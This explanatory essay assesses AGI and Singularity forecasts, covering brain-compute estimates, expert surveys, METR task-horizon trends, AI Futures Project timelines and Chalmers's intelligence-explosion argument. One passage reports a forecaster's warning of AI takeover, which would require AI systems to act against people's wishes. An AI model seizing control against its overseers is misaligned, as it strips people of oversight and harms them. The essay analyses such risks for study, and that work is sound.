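Fisher and Severini suspect that Bostrom's position, which looks the safest of the four, depends on the strong position. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* relies on surveys of experts instead of the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil. Only 31% of the people invited to the main survey replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. If those experts had absorbed Kurzweil's ideas, his conclusions would reappear in the results as probabilities. Fisher and Severini show only that this could have happened.

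They then set out three questions that everyone in the debate has to answer, and say that none of them allows a scientific proof:

1. Can a machine be intelligent, and could we tell?
2. How far ahead can anyone usefully predict technology?
3. Will technology grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate?

A strong transformationalist needs to be certain of a favourable answer to each of the three questions. Someone who was 90% sure of each answer, and treated them as independent, should be only about 73% sure of all three.

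### What recent evidence can settle

The evidence has advanced most on the first question. In 2024 Acemoglu argued that when nobody has good information about the right outcome, a model learns by copying people and so will not outperform them. In 2026 unreleased models trained on human work found weaknesses in cryptography that people had missed. Acemoglu's claim does not cover these findings, because experts can check whether a weakness is real. The findings do show that machine intelligence is clearly possible for problems with checkable answers. For tasks such as management, where success is hard to measure, his argument remains unanswered.

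The second half of the question, whether we could tell, is harder. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report that language models drafted and people checked, discuss a set of reasoning puzzles designed so that memorising answers would not help. By February 2026 one of Google's models scored about 85% on the newer version of the puzzles, but they could not tell whether it had become better at abstract reasoning or only at that kind of puzzle. If "intelligent" means that the machine understands, in Searle's sense, no score will show whether it is intelligent.

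There is little evidence on the second question. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI would arrive only once and had not yet arrived, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it. Skill at short, precise questions may not carry over to predicting AGI. A former analyst at the research firm Gartner, commenting on Perone's post, recalled that audits had scored one team's predictions at about 82%. The analyst also found that making five-year predictions for long enough to see how they turn out leads to "humility (or denial)". Sarma and colleagues, like Fisher and Severini, call the study of such long-range change "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a field whose members don't yet agree on what counts as evidence.

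The third question is more open to measurement than Fisher and Severini suggest. They compare the growth of innovations (I) with the growth of the bottlenecks (B) that hold up further progress. The result is Stagnation if B grows faster, a Steady-state if both grow at the same rate, and a Singularity if I grows faster. They contrast the Steady-state with exponential growth, but on their own assumptions it could be exponential too. They suppose that innovations add to technology in proportion to the level T already reached, which gives dT/dt = g·T. If g is constant, T grows exponentially. The three outcomes differ in whether g falls, stays the same or rises.

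People can measure g for a single technology over a few years. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, so g for the number of transistors on a chip was steady. But economists cited in *Machines of Loving Grace* found that keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. For sales of AI computing power, g is lower than in 2023 but still very high. Neither figure covers technology as a whole. Sarma and colleagues would track the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. But they warn that the field might need that share to rise just to maintain its present pace, in which case the rise would indicate a Steady-state.

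### How the forecast can help to bring itself about

Vinge's 1993 case for inevitability relied more on competition than on any trend curve. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," because automation gives such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Fisher and Severini also point to competition, but they argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

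A government that expects AGI to arrive whatever it does has little reason to hold back and a strong reason to be first. Its rivals see its spending and reach the same conclusion. Their combined spending may then bring AGI closer, which seems to confirm the forecast. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the case for racing depends on some other country already racing, or being likely to. If China is not planning to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent need to do so either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how the story of a US-China race has already taken hold, and warns that racing could lower safety standards.

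The chip industry offers a precedent. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore as saying that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that talk of inevitability is also convenient for engineers, because if they are only following a fixed course, they need not feel responsible for where it leads.

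*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a small experiment on self-fulfilling predictions, based on Newcomb's paradox. In the standard version, a player takes either a closed box alone or the closed box and a second box with a small, certain prize. The closed box holds a large prize only if a predictor expected the player to take it alone. In the experiment, 201 people played five rounds against an AI that, unknown to them, always predicted one box for one group and two boxes for the other. The share of people taking one box held steady in the first group, while the second group's choices diverged from the first's. Faith in AI may not fully explain this result, because the closed box is always empty when the AI always predicts two boxes, and players can learn to take both. An arms race is similar, because each side's forecast changes what the other side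 gains or loses by holding back.

Belief in a prediction can make it come true sooner, but only if the predicted machine is physically possible. No amount of investment will produce a transistor smaller than an atom. Technological races can also end. Apollo 10 set its speed record during the superpowers' race to the Moon, and *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests that the reasons nobody has gone faster since are, at root, political. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts can even make themselves less likely to come true if they alarm governments into regulating. Vinge called the Singularity an inevitable result of human competitiveness, but he also allowed for some choice. He added, "we are the initiators", and compared people to someone setting off an avalanche, who can still affect how it starts.

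### Religion in technical dress

Some critics trace confidence in the Singularity to religion. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase quoted in the SF Encyclopedia. Some Christians believe that Christ will take the faithful up to heaven in an event called the Rapture.

Kurzweil's predictions are easy to compare to religious beliefs. In *The Singularity Is Near* he writes that the Singularity will transform the human life cycle, "including death itself". *Machines of Loving Grace* describes fifty boxes of his late father's letters, music and bills, which he hopes AI will use to recreate his father. He expects intelligence to spread through space until "the universe wakes up". Fisher and Severini report that he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

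The idea may also have religious origins. Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, writes that the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin was almost surely the first to discuss technology accelerating towards a Singularity in which human intelligence becomes superintelligence. Fisher and Severini mention a possible direct link between Teilhard and transhumanism, the later movement to enhance people through technology. *Suffering and Sacrifice in an Unfinished Universe* (2020) acknowledges his interest in computers as a way to join humanity in a global mind, but gives theological reasons for qualifying the common description of him as a forerunner of transhumanism.

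*Artificial intelligence, extended cognition, and the narratives of cyberimmortality* examines how people use the extended mind theory to make the hope of digital immortality seem credible. The theory holds that thinking extends beyond the brain into the body and its surroundings. It gives that hope little support, because a mind that includes its body and surroundings would lose part of itself by leaving them.

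None of this shows that the forecasts are false, because a belief's origin does not determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, but the evidence for the Big Bang does not depend on his faith. Vinge noticed the religious parallel himself, and in a 1986 novel he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 coincided with what he considered objective evidence of a Singularity. The parallel is also weaker for Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion, which does not include eternal life.

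The parallel does give a reason to examine some claims more strictly, since people tend to be lenient with evidence for what they badly want. In 2009 Kurzweil said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, but this did not happen. He now expects medicine to start outpacing ageing in 2029, when he will be 81. It is fair to suspect wishful thinking in these predictions about ageing, but that has no bearing on whether machines can prove theorems.

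The parallel also reveals a gap in the argument for inevitability. Kurzweil describes the spread of order as the purpose of technological change, but measurements of computing power cannot show that history has a purpose. Without that assumption, his charts support only a conditional forecast like Bostrom's, which Popper would have allowed.

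## How dates are set: brain comparisons, surveys and task-length trends

Most forecasters have set dates for machine intelligence by comparing computers with the brain, by asking experts, or by measuring the length of tasks AI can complete and extending the trend. Each method depends on an assumption about what machine intelligence requires, and that assumption often affects the date more than the data do.

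### Comparing computers with brains

Brain-equivalent computing is an estimate of how many operations per second a computer needs to match a human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

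1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in an image, and it processes about ten images per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it therefore takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

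Moravec compared this result with chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing power of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about one-thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. The comparison is weak support for the estimate because nobody had measured that efficiency.

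The third step is the most doubtful. Moravec estimates that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume would give 10¹² instructions per second, a hundredth of his figure. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he explains that he chose volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

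Kurzweil reached similar numbers. In his 2001 essay he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His 2005 book gives a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶. The lower figure comes partly from work on hearing. A program that locates sounds as well as people do needs about 10¹¹ calculations per second, and the brain regions that do this contain roughly a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which implies about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

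A hundredfold range matters less when computing power grows exponentially. Multiplying computing power by 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by about ten years. With the three-year doubling time that Tuomi found, it would move the date by about twenty years.

Moravec's own estimates show this effect. He estimated the brain's power at about 10¹² operations per second in the early 1970s, 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach his target by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the target tenfold and cut the price to $1,000, but the date stayed at about 2030 because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

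The main objection is that powerful hardware does not come with the right software. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. He joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec replied that AI programs tend to improve as fast as the hardware available to researchers. He pointed to programs for reading printed text. On 10-MIPS computers, they relied on rules written by people, but at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

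Moravec's hardware forecast was accurate. In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers that performs about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. It cost $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, not including the rest of the computer. The card can run a small language model that holds a conversation, translates and writes short programs, but such a model does not equal a person. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and human-level AI did not follow then either.

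Training a capable model took far more computing power than running one. A brain working at Moravec's rate would perform about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 200 times as many, to train its 2023 model GPT-4. Moravec had foreseen this arrangement. He suggested that factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in robots, would learn from large sets of examples, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into each robot.

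Moravec was therefore largely right that learning on bigger machines would supply the software. McCarthy was partly right too, because researchers also needed new ideas, such as the transformer, the 2017 network design that most language models depend on. The comparison with the brain gave a good date for a piece of hardware, but no way to predict when someone would have those ideas.

### Asking experts

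Surveys rely on the judgement of people who know the field. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups by what year there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

The survey behind Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had the low response rate and selection problem that Fisher and Severini pointed out. About two-thirds of those invited from AGI conferences replied, and their median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers replied, with a median of 2050. People who go to AGI conferences probably take the idea more seriously than their colleagues, and researchers who think the question is silly may not reply.

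In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger and broader survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. The respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely. The date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job. The questions about occupations mentioned particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded people of practical obstacles. People also tend to give later dates when a survey names a year and asks for the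 probability than when it names a probability and asks for the year.

The answers also change quickly. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date for all tasks at 2060, a difference of 13 years. Knowing how to build AI systems may not make someone good at predicting them, especially on a question they have hardly considered before.

A defender of surveys can reply that changes in the answers to the same question are informative even if no single date deserves much trust. The researchers gave earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022 for both tasks and occupations. Surveys also show that many specialists consider AGI possible within their lifetimes. They are much less useful for choosing between dates like 2030 and 2045, because rewording the question can move the answer by more than 15 years.

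### Measuring the length of tasks

The newest method starts from what AI systems can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's task time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to do a task that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, based on more than a hundred software tasks.

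Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR times people on each task and has each model attempt it about eight times. It then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and s a number for how steeply success falls on longer tasks, the curve is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s).

When t equals h, the chance of success is one-half. If s is 1 and h is one hour, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of the time on tasks that take them four hours.

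In the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the recent trend in the new data at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and could not do so indefinitely.

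The measurements become less certain as tasks get longer. According to METR (2026), people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. As with the brain estimates, a constant error has a small effect on the date. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about five months. However, if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, those tasks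 would seem shorter than they are, which could distort the trend itself.

Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons may reflect this range, where difficulty hardly changes. Outside it, difficulty does rise almost steadily, which partly supports METR's method on longer tasks.

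A more serious question is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's original tasks have clear goals, and a computer can usually check the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how they use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33 and horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag the tests by about 20 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026, so the gap was widening. His comparison isn't exact, because he estimated the test horizons from a general index of AI capability and each company measured its work in its own way.

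METR has itself begun to test less tidy work. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

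### From task lengths to dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has done the most to turn METR's measurements into dates. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year.

The simplest version of the calculation uses three numbers: the current horizon H, the horizon R that the milestone requires, and the doubling time d. The time remaining is d × log₂(R/H). Suppose models can reliably do two-hour tasks and the milestone requires tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, which would take 40 months at four months per doubling and almost six years at seven months per doubling.

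Nobody knows what R should be. The group's December 2025 model forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo thought this required an 80% horizon of three years, while his colleague Eli Lifland thought it required about 125 years. The two figures are 5.4 doublings apart, or about two and a half years at the 5.5 months per doubling that both men then assumed. That is roughly the gap between their forecasts. The full model is more complicated, but their disagreement about R probably accounts for much of the gap.

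They also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay constant. The group argues that it will shrink. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. The group illustrates the idea with two straight lines. Suppose that after t hours of work a person's performance is p + q·t and an AI's is a + b·t. The AI starts ahead, so a is greater than p, but at first it gains less from each extra hour, so b is less than q. The lines cross at

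t = (a − p)/(q − b).

The AI is better at tasks shorter than the crossing point, and the person is better at longer ones. As b approaches q, the crossing point moves towards infinity, as Walsh's 1/(1 − t) does when t approaches 1. If a − p is 10 and q is 1, the crossing point is 20 hours when b is 0.5, 100 hours when b is 0.9 and 1,000 hours when b is 0.99.

A physicist who commented on the model on the AI Futures Project blog disputed both the lines and the conclusion. Studies that give AI systems more computing time on a problem usually find that each extra hour helps less, and that progress may stop altogether. An AI also doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A software engineer might do the equivalent of ten years of uninterrupted programming in a whole career, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would already be doing more than most people could. Chess programs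 far surpass the best players without solving infinitely long problems. On this view, the horizon could keep doubling at a steady rate long after AI had overtaken people.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had concluded that the method had "huge weaknesses", because it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. It therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The group assumes that uplift minus 1, the part due to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of around May 2028.

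It is easier to estimate the required uplift than the required time horizon, but current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower bound, based on a METR study whose result METR itself thought was too low. The average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff was 4, but employees may well overestimate how much their tools help them.

The group's median forecasts have moved both earlier and later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening.

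| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Many readers misunderstood the first forecast because of the title *AI 2027*. When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. The most likely year can come before the median because the remaining probability is spread over many later years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates in the story were close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing.

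The forecasts moved later with the December 2025 model, then earlier again in the spring. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the second change. METR's new data showed faster growth, and Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their doubling times to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his required horizon from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that cut alone brings his date forward by about six months.

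In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the newest forecast (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such an AI would rather keep it and have no human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks, and so able to automate all office work.

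The main reason was a report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was now doing part of the research, though METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4%. Either something unlikely had happened, the model's probability was too low, or the new estimate was too high. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

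The group can fairly reply that forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and it does check its predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Few AI forecasters publish anything so easy to test. Even so, Kokotajlo's main date moved from 2028 to late 2029 and then to 2027 within about 20 months, partly because the milestone changed. The range of dates he considers plausible therefore matters more than the middle year.

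### Forecasts in late 2026 and a test on real work

Other prominent forecasters expect major milestones soon, but not always the same ones. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has suggested training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

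Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg gave an earlier date for an easier milestone. He provisionally put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). By minimal AGI, Legg means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. Most people could not have discovered general relativity, so a machine could meet Legg's standard and still fail Hassabis's test.

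Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano said in a podcast he thought a takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. A risk can be high without being above 50%, so this is not a median date for AGI. A takeover would also require AI systems to act against people's wishes, which a forecast of their abilities does not cover. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

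Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a median of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. The thirteen-year gap overstates their disagreement, because automating everything is a larger task than automating AI research. They still disagree about whether AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, with Erdil putting the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

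Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could make enough progress without more chips and data. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn, to disappear quickly once AI does the research. Both could accept METR's measurements and still disagree, because those measurements do not show whether success on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to the rest of research.

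Epoch AI tested that kind of work directly in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own research and had people grade the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

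The test covers one organisation's work, and companies have stronger unreleased models. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. There is also some evidence of better research judgement. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 equalled human experts at choosing promising research directions, though only on problems with checkable answers. METR (2026) tested an early version of the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than an earlier Claude model on checkable tasks. METR thought it unlikely, however, that the model could fully automate AI research.

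Hong found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A company could not safely replace its human researchers with an AI that had these faults, so the AI Futures Project's latest forecast can come true only if the faults are mostly gone by the end of 2027.

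## Whether self-improving machines would run away

If AI can do the work of AI researchers by the end of 2027, as the AI Futures Project predicts, progress would speed up, but it might then settle at the new pace or slow down again. Good's argument left this open. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned Good's idea into numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails.

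### The argument in three premises

Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI within centuries, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
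3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will arrive within centuries, loosely speaking, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was that people or machines would choose not to continue creating such systems. He deliberately kept the time scales loose. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived before 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so Searle's objection about understanding does not affect the argument.

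Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. He also argues from evolution. The second premise depends on how people build AI. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but they have no easy way to improve the method. Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so a machine built with either should soon have a better successor.

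The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best machine people can build is 10% more intelligent than they are. Because that machine is people's best design, the thesis implies that it can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. The successor can do the same, and so on. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough to reach it.

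### Shrinking, equal and growing gains

Without the proportionality thesis, the outcome depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. The table starts with people at 100 points of intelligence and a first gain of 10 points.

| Generation | Each gain half the last | Equal gains | Each gain twice the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 130 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 130 | 170 |
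| 10 | 119.98 | 200 | 10,330 |
| Limit | 120 | None | None |

If the human level is 100 points and the first gain is 10, the outcome depends on the size of later gains. If each gain is half the previous one, every machine still builds a better one, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If every gain is 10 points, growth has no limit, but reaching a hundred times the human level takes 990 generations. If each gain is double the previous one, reaching that level takes ten generations.

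The cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen used repeated square roots to show how a process that feeds on its own results can settle down. Starting from 100, they fall to 10, 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33, approaching 1, which is its own square root. Starting from 0.01, they rise towards the same limit. The example shows that repetition alone does not guarantee runaway growth, but not that AI design follows such a rule. Heylighen argued that a lack of values, which need a rich environment, could slow an intelligence explosion until it converged. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that an AI could have such an environment.

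The AI researcher Drew McDermott called the argument unsound, because a series of ever smaller improvements can reach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had ruled this out by definition. He calls the first machine above human level AI₁, and the gap in intelligence between it and its creator δ. A later machine belongs to the series only if it is at least δ more intelligent than its builder. If δ is 10 points, the machine at 115 in the table does not belong, and the series stops at AI₁.

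This answer makes the argument valid, but the argument now depends entirely on the premise that every machine in the series will produce another. A definition cannot show that such machines are possible. Chalmers accepts that he has no conclusive argument, and that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. But he points out that the thesis only needs to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

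His evidence for the thesis is that small differences between people lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing and the average person are both human, so comparing them gives little evidence about machines far more intelligent than either. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design (reported in Awret's 2012 *Introduction* to the debate).

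A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks parodied Good's argument. A "superteacher" better than any existing teacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, probably because a student's brain limits what any teacher can achieve. The parody does not refute Good, because AI designers can change the brain as well as the lessons, but it shows that his argument depends on facts about the thing being improved.

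According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Whether gains are linear, however, depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Chalmers concedes that his own argument would fail on some scales, so a test of the thesis needs a quantity people can measure without first agreeing on a scale of intelligence.

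### Walsh's six objections

In 2016, Walsh gave six objections to the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence. One adapts Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast but would still be unlikely to play chess. Walsh argues that speed alone does not produce intelligence, and that human intelligence also takes years of experience. The objection works against the claim that faster chips would make a weak system clever, but it works much less well if the system is already capable. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. People could not compete with such a being even if it never had a thought beyond those of the geniuses.

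Walsh also sees no reason why the human level should be a tipping point. But the loop can start at any level where a system can build a better one, even below the human level. Walsh's stronger point is that believers assume people are clever enough to build the machine that starts the loop, which is much of what they need to prove.

His "meta-intelligence" objection distinguishes doing a task from getting better at it. He wrote that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but speech recognition had not improved deep learning. That was a fair description of 2016. But designing a learning algorithm is also a task, and AI systems have begun to do parts of it. Ord lists AI systems that have found better ways to train neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the main calculation in those networks.

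Two more objections are that physical laws constrain any thinking machine and that intelligence may have a ceiling of its own. A ceiling would end an explosion, but it could be well above the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum, and Walsh agrees that there is no reason to place the ceiling near the human level. Ord adds that growth might stop well below any ultimate limit because of the type of chip, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data.

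Walsh's other limit is computational complexity. If a problem takes twice as long with each item added, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case, however fast the computer. But people face the same barriers and get by with shortcuts that usually work. A machine could be far better than people at finding such shortcuts even if it never solved the worst cases.

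Diminishing returns are the most serious of the six. Walsh says most AI systems have improved quickly at first and then run into great difficulty. He also quotes the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who described a "complexity brake" in which scientists need more specialised knowledge to go further as they learn more about a natural system. Chalmers replies that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. Neither side had measurements from AI research to support its guess, but economists had studied the same problem in other fields.

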